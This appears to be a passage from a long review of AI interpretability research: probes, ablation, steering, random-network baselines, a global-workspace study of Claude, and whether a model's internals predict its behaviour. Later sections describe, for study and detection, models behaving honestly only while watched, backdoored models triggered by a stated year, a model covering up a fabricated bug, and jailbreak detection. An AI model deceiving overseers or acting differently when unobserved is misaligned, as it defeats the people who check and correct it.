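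The tasks a model performs may also depend on fairly few neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the set of neurons responsible for a behavior was roughly as small as the set of sparse autoencoder features needed for it. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons corresponded to separate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing their activations changed the answer. This weakens one of the main reasons for training a sparse autoencoder, since researchers can trace a circuit through the model's own neurons.

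However, "few" is relative to the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each word or word fragment to limit the rise in their loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Individual neurons may be easier to interpret in a larger model, but a full explanation of any single prediction gets longer.

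### What goes in and what comes out

Most of this work labels a neuron by what makes it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output. When a neuron in a language model fires, the model multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. Because the list is fixed, the neuron can only move the total in one direction or its exact opposite, whatever made it fire.

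One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 raises the probability of the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate it did not mention the name. The neuron looks like a good example of polysemanticity if we consider only its inputs, since password cracking has nothing to do with the Bible, but it has a single effect on the output, which is to make "John" more likely.

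Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that the same output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers of a model. Facts were more spread out, and researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

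The result supports Cammarata's view if the goal is to explain why a model produced a certain word, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use a neuron as a detector. An engineer who used the "John" neuron to detect requests for help with password cracking would get false alarms whenever a user asked about the Gospels. In the second part of the study, neurons could detect harmful text, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

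### Readable parts and predictable wholes

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Hindustan Times reports that he worries researchers might understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the newspaper's deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and a plan could involve more than two neurons.

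Estimates of how much researchers understand therefore vary enormously. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that they understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an article in *MIT Technology Review*. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because Cammarata is counting neurons that someone can label, while Hilton is describing how the whole model works. Brette's three gears are a small example of the same gap between understanding the parts and understanding the whole. Cammarata expects the labels to help close it, because each neuron understood limits what its neighbors could be doing, as in a crossword. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what the field needs.

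*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post (testingthewaters, 2026), proposes a more direct test of progress, which is whether an explanation based on neurons helps researchers predict what a model will do better than they could from reading the prompt. They would try this on unusual material, such as gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Brain scans had to meet the same standard by adding to what a questionnaire could predict. Tigges and colleagues have shown that a short description can predict when one neuron will fire, but this doesn't establish whether many such descriptions together would let anyone predict what the whole model will do.

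## Methods and theories that AI research took from brain science

Researchers study the internals of AI models with much the same methods that neuroscientists use on brains. They decode activity, remove or stimulate parts, and compare patterns of response. Each method supports one kind of conclusion, but people often draw a stronger one.

### Four shared methods

A probe is the AI counterpart of the decoders that read the angle of stripes from a mouse's visual cortex. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results:

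score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

To build a probe for whether a film review is favorable, a researcher records a model's activations for many labeled reviews and fits the probe's weights so that favorable reviews get positive scores and unfavorable ones get negative scores. If the probe also works on new reviews, the activations contain information about the review's tone that a weighted sum can extract. The model may still not use this information, just as the mice did not seem to use most of what their visual cortex contained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which probes detected properties that a model had carried over from its input but never used.

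If removing a part breaks a function, the intact system needed that part, at least under the conditions of the test. The part need not perform the function itself, as the "Donkey Kong transistors" on the microchip showed. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a part doesn't matter. If a model has two routes to the right answer and either is enough, removing one route changes nothing, but removing both makes the model fail. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in language models and called it the "hydra effect".

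Steering resembles the electrical stimulation that changed monkeys' judgments of moving dots. A researcher adds a chosen direction v to a model's activations h, with a strength α:

h → h + αv

If pushing a model's activity in a particular direction changes its behavior as expected, activity in that direction can influence the behavior. This doesn't show that the model normally produces the behavior that way, just as moving a car by pushing it doesn't show how the car normally moves. A strong intervention may also create activity that never occurs naturally. Méloux and colleagues cite interventions that worked by activating a different pathway from the one the researchers thought they were editing.

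Similarity analysis compares systems whose parts don't correspond, such as a monkey's brain and an artificial network. Researchers show both systems the same pictures and, for each pair of pictures, measure how much each system's responses differ. Suppose the monkey's responses differ by 1 for a dog and a cat, 4 for a dog and a car, and 4 for a cat and a car, and the network's differ by 2, 8 and 7. The two lists have a correlation of 0.99, which researchers can calculate without matching neurons to units. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used 92 pictures, which make 4,186 pairs, to show that a region of the visual cortex groups objects similarly in humans and monkeys.

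A high correlation means both systems treat the same pictures as similar, but they may rely on different features. If every animal in the pictures stood on grass and every vehicle on a road, a network that detected only the color green would group the pictures much as a brain that recognized animals would.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to respond to the photographs.

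A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. At the usual 5% significance level, a test on pure noise gives a false positive one time in twenty, so 10,000 such tests will produce about 500 false positives. A stricter level of 0.1% still leaves about 10. Neighboring volumes also share some of their noise, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like an active brain region.

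The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, each result must have a p-value of 0.000005 or less, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole scan to 5% or less. This makes weak but real effects harder to detect, which is why Marek and colleagues needed thousands of people to link brain connections to traits.

Other problems needed more than a correction. Méloux and colleagues recount that research groups reached different results when they analyzed the same scans to answer the same question. Some researchers also selected the brain regions most strongly correlated with a trait and then reported the strength of the correlation from the same data, which exaggerated it.

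### Plausible explanations of random networks

For an AI researcher, the equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues list several methods that have produced plausible explanations of such networks, including probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches, and maps that highlight the parts of a picture a network supposedly relied on. In their own example, they gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialized version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A simple probe could tell favorable from unfavorable sentences more often than chance.

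This failure probably has a different cause from the salmon's. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so the positive results were flukes. A random network contains information about its input. It scrambles the words in the same way each time, so sentences containing "awful" produce different activations from sentences containing "wonderful", and the probe can learn the difference from the labels. A larger sample would then confirm the result instead of exposing it as a fluke, and the mistake would be to attribute to the model what the probe learned in training.

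The solution is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on B random networks and counts how many, k, score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this good if training made no difference, is then about:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks for each test. If none matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. A single match raises p to 0.095, so with only 20 networks, one chance match can hide a real difference.

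When this test was run on film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In a third test, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations for their names. The model's initial representations of the words already contained some geographical information, but probes on the trained model's final layers did better than probes on versions with randomized layers.

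Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, similarly tested sparse autoencoders on trained and randomized versions of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Another AI model wrote a description of each feature based on texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature. In the larger models, these judgments were about as accurate for features from randomized networks as for those from trained networks.

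The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the model's representation of each word with new random numbers every time the word appeared. This suggests that the random networks scored well because they preserved the identity of each word.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words activated each feature. They used entropy, the measure of uncertainty introduced earlier. A feature that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract. In random networks, features stayed tied to one or a few words. A feature for a single word is very easy to describe, which helps to explain the high scores.

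### Ruling out other explanations

Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include random networks for comparison. Researchers can also build other null models, such as by shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations. But Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network a very low bar, because it shows only that training made a difference, and several incompatible explanations of what training achieved might still fit the evidence.

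When a model has two routes to the right answer, A and B, either one passes a test that checks only whether a proposed circuit gives the right answers on its own. Two teams could therefore do flawless experiments and publish contradictory explanations, one attributing the behavior to A and the other to B.

Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers specify which questions an explanation should answer, what forms it may take and how to score its mistakes. Let q be one of the questions, such as "what happens without A?", and let S(q) be the answer that the explanation implies. If D measures how far that answer is from the true one, the explanation's error is:

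L = average over all q of D(true answer to q, S(q))

The evidence identifies an explanation if no rival achieves an equally low error. In the example, also asking what happens without A, without B and without both is enough to identify one. "A does it" wrongly implies that the model will fail without A, and "B does it" wrongly implies that it will fail without B. Only "either is enough" gives the right answer to every question. More questions distinguish more explanations, but each added question requires further experiments.

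Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that when the evidence can't settle which explanation is right, researchers should report the range of explanations that remain and their confidence in each, as a clinical trial reports a range for the size of an effect. Researchers must still decide which questions are worth asking, and a theory of what the system does can help.

### Global workspace theory

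The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialized processes that work in parallel and largely in isolation, such as those for recognizing faces, understanding sentences and keeping one's balance. People are unaware of most of this work. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all the processes at once. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

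Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of the theory based on neurons, in which cells with long fibers amplify one piece of information and spread it across the brain. These cells are most common in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, and in the temporal areas that handle later stages of processing. When a stimulus is just strong enough for a person to notice, activity suddenly grows and spreads about a quarter of a second later. The researchers call this ignition. A slightly weaker stimulus produces only a brief, local response.

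Global workspace theory is mostly about how information flows, so it could be true of a system whose codes are nothing like a brain's. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the company's model Claude has something like a global workspace. They began with the theory's most practical criterion, that people can report what is in their workspace. They looked for activity that makes the model more likely to say a given word, now or later, and then tested whether this activity had the workspace's other properties.

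### The Jacobian lens

The running total that each layer of a language model adds to is a long list of numbers, and the model keeps a separate one for each word or word fragment it reads. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total by a fixed table, W, to score every entry in its vocabulary as a possible next word. The Jacobian lens translates a running total from an earlier layer into words:

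1. Change the running total at one layer very slightly and measure how the final totals change, both at that position in the text and at every later one. For tiny changes, the effect is proportional to the change, so a table of slopes can describe it. Mathematicians call this table a Jacobian.
2. Do the same at many positions in 1,000 texts and average the tables. The result is a single table, J, for that layer.
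3. To read a running total h, multiply it by J, adjust its scale as the model normally would, and multiply by W.
4. Rank the words by their scores. The top few are the readout.

In symbols, with softmax turning the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Suppose a change of 0.01 in some direction raises the later score for "spider" by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, averaging 2. A change might make "spider" more likely in a single text for reasons peculiar to that text, but averaging over many texts picks out directions that generally lead toward the word. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and reads every layer as if it were the last.

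The method gives each word its own direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 of these directions were typically active at once in the middle layers. They use the name "J-space" for the part of a model's activations that a combination of so few directions can reproduce. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

### Five properties of a workspace

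The theory implies that a workspace's contents should be available for report, open to deliberate control, used in reasoning and usable for many purposes, and that automatic processes should not need them. Gurnee and colleagues tested all five predictions, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They mainly used a swap, which exchanges the strengths of two words' directions in the model's activity and leaves the rest unchanged.

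When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the readout before the model answered. After they swapped "soccer" for "rugby", the model said "rugby". To test whether the effect was specific to the J-space, they split the model's representations of various concepts into a J-space part, typically 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space parts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders at the same strength.

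The model also had some control over what appeared in the readout. When the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". A topic appeared most when they told the model to think about it, less when they told the model to ignore it, and least when they didn't mention it. People told not to think of a white bear have similar trouble suppressing the thought.

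One test of reasoning used questions such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions like this, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 70% of the time. These swaps took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that they changed a step in the reasoning. If they had worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained a little of "8", both kinds of swap would have taken effect at the same depth.

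The evidence for flexible use was weaker. Swapping "France" for "China" correctly changed the model's answers about capital, language and continent. But across 16 types of question, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps of countries were the most reliable, and swaps of number words did poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that a single word's direction sometimes captures a concept badly. That may be true, but it also makes it hard to count any failed swap as evidence against the theory.

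In the most revealing test, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the same language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so someone who only decoded the activity might have concluded that the model used this representation in every task. The swap showed that the model relied on it only to name the language or reason about it.

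In another test, the relevant information appeared in the J-space only when the model had to report it or reason with it. The model could break lines of text at the right width although no numbers appeared there. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but the model still broke its lines in the same places.

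### What ablation removed and spared

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to output next, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning rather than just block its output.

The model still wrote fluently. It did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative and whether sentences were grammatical, and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell to nearly zero when the researchers ablated the widest band of layers. Its summaries, translations, analogies, sonnets and answers to trivia questions became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on math problems fell much less if it could write out its steps, presumably because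 it could then read its intermediate results in what it had written.

Almost any damage tends to affect difficult tasks first, so this pattern alone is weak evidence for a workspace. The Spanish test is better evidence because only naming the language of a passage was affected, even though that is at least as easy as continuing the passage.

The ablated model also used flatter, more mechanical language to describe both its own experience and what another person might be feeling, for instance on opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The ablation therefore seems to have affected how the model writes about experience in general, so the change is not evidence that the model had lost an experience of its own.

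### Dehaene and Naccache on the comparison

Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment on the study, and some of their suggestions led to new experiments. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they found many points of agreement. The J-space contains what the model can report and holds a small share of the model's information, and many other parts of the network read from it and write to it. The model needs it for deliberate reasoning but not for routine tasks. They were particularly struck that nobody had designed it, and suggested that brains and artificial networks may arrive at the same solution because both have to chain steps of reasoning and reuse intermediate results.

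They also noted several differences. One was that the first draft of the study had no evidence of ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model a blend of two countries, A and B, by mixing the numbers that represent their names:

(1 − α)B + αA

In early layers, the activity changed gradually as α increased. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to its pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them, much as the theory predicts.

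The J-space holds fewer separate items than its 25 active directions suggest, because many of the directions are for related words. That number had seemed too large because people can usually keep only three or four things in mind. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any time, with one or two in any single layer. When a list changed from animals to colors, the animals disappeared within a few words.

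The theory predicts specialized workspace neurons in the brain, whereas the J-space consists of directions across the same units that carry everything else. Dehaene and Naccache think this difference matters for neuroscience but not for whether a machine could have a workspace. The brain's workspace also keeps its contents active through loops between regions, but information passes through Claude's layers only once for each word. Claude can, however, write something down and read it back. It can also retrieve its activity from much earlier in the text, while human working memory fades within seconds.

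Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it enter the workspace, so they take the results as a sign that Claude may have some form of conscious processing. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

### Did the theory predict anything new?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* that the study was almost certain to succeed. The lens selects activity that affects what the model might output, so it is unsurprising that the activity is reportable and that later layers use it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens, which is not based on the theory, reveals much of the same structure.

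Other researchers had also made some of the main findings without setting out to test the theory. One team used the logit lens to read the intermediate step in questions like the one about the spider, and changed the answer by editing that step. Another found that activity in a model's middle layers switches sharply as its input changes gradually, which resembles ignition.

The study's evidence that the workspace occupies a distinct band of layers is also uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues used similarity analysis to compare how the words' directions are arranged in different layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found an early, a middle and a late block of layers, and they called the middle one the workspace. They admit that they drew its later boundary partly after seeing the results, and that the blocks are less distinct in some models. The Intrinsic Perspective shows an early analysis by someone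 else in which several open models have no clear three-part structure, although Hoel cautions that it isn't an exact replication. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the study's other findings on an open model.

The best case that the theory predicted something new comes from tests that psychologists designed for people. In one, a person must avoid the first answer that comes to mind, which is supposed to require conscious control. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Ablating the direction for "France" in the early part of the workspace barely affected its ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country.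 The way the lens works does not guarantee this result, and it is hard to see why anyone would have looked for it without the theory.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test based on conditioning. People can learn that one event predicts another without being aware of the link if the two overlap, but they seem to need awareness if a second or two separates them. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words between them. Preliminary results suggest that ablating the J-space impairs the model's predictions when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent. But longer gaps may simply make the task harder, so the experiment needs a comparison with an equally difficult task that, according to the theory, should not depend on the workspace.

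The study also led to a new way of training models. If a model reasons using words it might output, training its answers about a situation should change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on the answers it should give if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles, but not on how to behave in the task itself. On a test of whether the model would admit that it had fabricated a software bug in an earlier step, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the most dishonest. Ablating the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", which had become more active after the training, raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. On a second test, of whether the model would follow hidden instructions to deceive users, the training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05,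 and ablation raised it only to 0.23.

This result is striking, but it depends more on the finding that Claude reasons with words than on global workspace theory, since people's conscious thoughts also include images, sounds and planned movements. The theory was mainly useful as a source of experiments, several of which gave results that would have been hard to guess. Its parts specific to neurons, such as dedicated cells and loops between brain regions, had no direct counterpart in the model.

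The theory also doesn't specify which of a model's tasks should need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't reliably predict this, and that one could define a task as automatic if the model can do it without the J-space. Under that definition, no experiment could show that an automatic task depends on the J-space.

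## Whether a model's internals predict its behaviour

Gurnee and colleagues could change Claude's answers by editing its activations, but they could not reliably say in advance which tasks would need the workspace. Being able to control a model doesn't mean being able to predict it, and premise 5 of the skeptical argument is that a model's internals add as little to predictions of its behavior as a person's neurons add to predictions of theirs. Two recent arguments give the premise some support, and several teams have tested it by comparing predictions from internals with predictions from behavior on the same question.

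### Helices and doughnuts

In an Astral Codex Ten essay on next-token prediction, Scott Alexander distinguishes the process that shaped a system from what the system does when it thinks. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing arithmetic thinks about carrying the one, not reproduction. Similarly, training selected Claude's weights for predicting the next token (a word or word fragment), but Claude does not have to solve a math problem by recalling which tokens usually follow others.

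Alexander's example of the underlying low-level processes is the helices Claude uses to break lines of text. Claude has to compare the number of characters so far with the width of the line. Giving each possible count its own dimension would work, but a 100-character line would need 100 dimensions. Using a single dimension, with larger numbers further along it, would make the comparison difficult. Claude learned to use six dimensions, in which the counts form a coiled curve.

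A model can detect a particular difference between two numbers more easily if it represents them along a curve instead of a straight line. Suppose it places each number n on a circle of radius 1, at an angle of 3n degrees, and compares two numbers by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. This gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the numbers are equal. To detect that three characters remain, the model can first rotate the count by 9 degrees. With a count of 42 and a width of 45, both points are then at 135 degrees and the result is 1, the maximum. With a count of 35, it is 0.93. On a straight line, the product of the count and the width simply grows with the count, so it doesn't peak when three characters remain. A single circle still separates neighboring counts poorly, because an error of one character lowers the result only from 1 to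 0.999. With more dimensions, the curve can bend more sharply and separate them better.

The closest parallel Alexander found in the brain involves grid cells. In 2022 Richard Gardner and colleagues reported that the joint activity of a group of grid cells in rats lies on a surface shaped like a doughnut. Each cell fires at places that form a repeating grid, so moving one grid spacing in either of two directions brings the activity back to where it started. Two independent loops of this kind make a doughnut. Rats and people can find their way around without knowing about this structure.

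Alexander also compares how brains and models learn. According to predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register and adjusts its connections when its predictions are wrong. Alexander considers this a close but inexact counterpart of next-token prediction. In many versions of the theory, though, higher brain areas predict the current activity of lower areas, not the next sensation. In the theory, the brain also computes errors all the time, whereas a language model computes them only in training.

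The evidence for the parallel is also disputed. Language models' activations predict brain activity well in people listening to stories, and some researchers took this as a sign that the brain also works by predicting the next word. In 2024 Antonello and Huth found that the activations best at predicting upcoming words matched the brain less well than others in the same model. They suggested that models match the brain because the models capture many properties of language. Alexander's main point doesn't depend on predictive coding, since evolution is enough to show that a selection process need not resemble the thoughts it produces.

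The line-break study also suggests that internals this remote from ordinary thinking can still help predict a model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers found short strings of characters that disrupt the model's count when inserted into a text, much as an optical illusion misleads the eye. Someone who knew only that Claude keeps track of line length would have had no reason to expect this.

### Squeezing a terabyte into a paragraph

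Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott object to low-level explanations on more practical grounds. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that researchers should study complex systems from the top down. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain people neuron by neuron. The article is partly a response to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hopes for something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

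Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument is about compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would be at least a billion times shorter than the model. If a description that short captured what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

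This is a good argument against explaining everything a model does in a paragraph, but it doesn't rule out a short answer to a narrow question. Whether a model will refuse a certain request is a single bit, however large the model is. Explanations can also leave out stored facts. For example, "It finds the state that the city is in, then that state's capital" describes how a model answers thousands of questions without listing any cities. If the argument ruled out all short explanations, it would also rule out top-down ones, such as a paragraph about a model's character.

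Hendrycks and Hiscott are more convincing about rare cases. Much of a model's complexity may exist to handle inputs that no simple rule covers, and a short explanation leaves these out first. A description that was wrong about one request in a million would be excellent by the standards of psychology, but if the model answered a billion requests a day, the description would be wrong a thousand times a day. Those might be the requests that matter to someone worried about a rare disaster.

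Sceptics also argue that explanations of a model's internals have a poor track record on new examples. In one study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on a different set of sentences. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed one task, and the parts they identified worked less well when the format changed slightly.

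However, Hendrycks and Hiscott favor studying internals through representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. They object to explanations built from small parts, so their argument gives premise 5 little support.

### Why watching the model may not be enough

Some critics argue that large models are computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting what they will do takes at least as much computation as running them. On this view, the best way to find out how a model will behave in some environment is to put it there and watch. Ecologists face a similar problem, because many local interactions affect how a forest responds to a new species or a change in climate.

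A common reply is that a forecast can leave out most of the detail. Someone who knows roughly how a chess program stronger than any human chooses its moves can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict every move. Prediction can be more or less difficult depending on the question, so an impossibility result for exact forecasts has little bearing on rough ones. An imprecise signal from a model's internals could be enough for a rough forecast of its behaviour.

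Watching a model also fails to show how it will behave unobserved if it behaves well only because it is being watched. Suppose that one model is honest and another gives the same answers in every test but lies when it detects that the test is over. Those tests cannot tell the two models apart. Their weights must differ, because models with identical weights would also behave the same way after the test. In such a case, premise 2 of the skeptical argument, that others can learn the relevant facts by watching, listening and asking, is false.

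In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried to detect this kind of difference in models they had trained to misbehave only after a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024. They built a probe from the difference between a model's activations when it said yes and when it said no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, although they had not used the trigger or the misbehavior to build it. The researchers could therefore predict misbehavior from a crude signal without explaining how the model recognized the trigger. But deliberately training a model to respond to a trigger may leave an unusually clear signal, and concealment that arose without such training could be harder to detect.

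In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts defends interpretability but concedes much of the criticism, and admits that he cannot point to a success in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behavior, and the company fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to study the model's circuits. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects behavioral tests to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

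Potts is also hopeful because people designed and built neural networks, which should make them easier to understand than living things. The 6502 microchip, which people also designed, is a reason for caution. Researchers also have no plans to consult for what a network learns in training, as they would for a device designed by an engineer.

### What the formal results prove

An explanation of a model often describes a second network that stands in for part of it. This may be a sparse autoencoder, which copies a layer's activations, or a transcoder, which imitates the layer's calculation. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) developed a way to prove how closely such a stand-in matches the original. Despite the title, they did not prove that interpretability is impossible.

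Let M(h) be what the model's layer computes from activations h, and let S(h) be what the stand-in computes. For a sparse autoencoder, M(h) is simply h. The stand-in is faithful to within δ over a set of activations if, for every h in the set and every coordinate i:

|M(h)ᵢ − S(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ

The set can contain infinitely many activations, so Ladner and Althoff calculate with ranges instead of checking each one. If x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 3, then 2x − y must be between −1 and 4. Carrying ranges through every step of both networks gives an upper bound on the true δ, though it may be larger than necessary. Searching for inputs on which the networks disagree gives a lower bound.

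In GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer and larger in later ones. Small changes in wording also affected which 20 features were most active in the stand-ins for five families of models. In the worst cases found, replacing one word with a synonym left about 11 to 18 of the 20 features the same, averaged over layers, depending on the model and type of stand-in. When another model rephrased the sentence, only about 5 to 14 stayed the same.

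In one example, features related to biology disappeared from the description of a request about how to culture a sample. An auditor who relied on these features might have approved a dangerous request. But Ladner and Althoff found this case by searching among activations close to those of real paraphrases, so there may be no sentence that produces it. Some of the instability may also come from the model itself, since GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word.

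Retraining one of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders reduced the guaranteed δ by about 90%. Even then, the method could prove only two or three of the 20 features stable under every change in wording it covered. So far, the guarantees apply only to single layers, not to a whole model. They limit how far someone should trust a feature's label, but not how well internals in general could predict behaviour.

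A result in Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, does limit this. Let X be a new question for a model and Y its answer. Let D be a record of earlier questions and answers, V the model's own explanation of its behavior, and W the output of an interpretability tool. If a forecaster who makes the best possible use of D, V and X also receives W, the forecaster's accuracy can rise by at most:

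√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the conditional mutual information, used earlier to measure what neural detail adds to mental facts, in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). If the tool adds no information beyond the behavioral record, accuracy cannot improve. In the example of the colleague and Room 12, a brain recording added 0.006 bits, which could raise accuracy by at most about 4.6 percentage points. The actual gain would be zero, because a forecaster would predict that she will do as she intends whether the probability is 97% or 93%. Information can therefore change a forecaster's confidence without making more predictions correct.

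### Probes against features

In experiments run since 2025, a model's internals helped predict its behavior mainly when researchers had trained it to follow a hidden rule or habit and gave the forecaster little reliable behavioral evidence. Internals did not help predict unexpected behavior that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. Probes, which make predictions from internals without explaining them, have often done better than methods that try to identify the concepts a model uses.

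In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes and sparse autoencoders detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team trained the detectors on about 4,000 requests, then tested them on about 3,900 from different collections and with different jailbreaks.

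A probe that could use all the activations in one layer had an AUC of more than 0.999 on the new requests. A detector based on a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, a detector could fit them and did well on similar requests, but distinctly worse on the new ones. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a detector based on a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. A probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's copy of the activations, which suggests that the copy had lost relevant information.

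The features did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for separating harmless requests from harmful ones seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team corrected this before the comparison, which probably helped the probe, since it might otherwise have learned the same shortcut. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study across many datasets, found that simpler methods could detect such flaws too, and that adding sparse autoencoders to other detectors did not consistently improve them.

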